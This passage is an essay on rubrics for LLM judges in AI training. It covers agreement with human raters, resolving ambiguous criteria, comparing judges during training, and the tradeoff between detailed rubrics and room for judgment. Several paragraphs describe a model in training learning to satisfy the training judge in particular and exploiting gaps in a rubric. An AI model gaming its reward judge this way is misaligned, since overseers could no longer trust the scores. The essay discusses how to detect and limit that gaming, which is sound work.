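Examples are a natural way to pass on what raters know, much as weekly case discussions helped psychiatric raters agree on what was "bizarre", but the results so far are mixed. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave two models rubrics for student essays with three scored examples and some extra context, and had them judge each criterion separately. For one essay question, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose on all five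 traits, for instance from 0.47 to 0.55 for ideas, while Llama 3.1's improved on none and fell on most. An evaluator therefore has to test a new rubric with the judge that will use it.

When the judges fill a gap in the rubric differently, *Agreement Without Alignment* recommends using their disagreement to find the unclear criterion, then using a few human scores or the original instructions to decide what it should mean. That works if the people who gave the scores were entitled to decide. Raters hired to score dialogues can report how they understood "in depth", but they can't decide how cautious a medical assistant should be. Whoever is responsible for the assistant should decide that, with advice from physicians. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a practical way to find such questions in content moderation. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy, and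 if the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who write the policy.

Checking has to continue throughout training because the model's answers change as it learns. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. But both judges use the same rubric, so comparing them can't detect a fault in the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors while keeping the original requirements.

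### How much to write down

The case for detailed rubrics is much the same as the case for DSM-III, which is that people can inspect, test and argue about written criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues could discover that 90% of the weight rewarded adding material only because the rubrics listed every item. If a judge had scored each answer only for "quality", the same preference might have existed with no way to find it. Detail also lets an author protect the few requirements that matter most, for example with a failure clause.

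The case for leaving room for judgment is that a list is never complete, and a model in training will learn to exploit what is missing. Rubric writers also tend to list what judges can easily check, as the St Louis psychiatrists preferred durations and events to flatness of feeling. Huynh and colleagues found that judges tended to agree less with people when a rubric was more complex. Exact rules can also give silly results. If the office requires 24 hours' notice, an agent will fail for moving a meeting to the next morning even when all six members asked it to. The rubric writer can add an exception, but other odd cases will need their own.

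Developers can use both approaches if they keep them apart. They can train a model with a detailed rubric and hold back a test in which people or strong judges simply choose the better answer. Because the test doesn't affect the rewards, the model can't learn to satisfy it directly. But this protection weakens if the developers train twenty versions and keep whichever does best on the test, since they are then selecting for the test as well.
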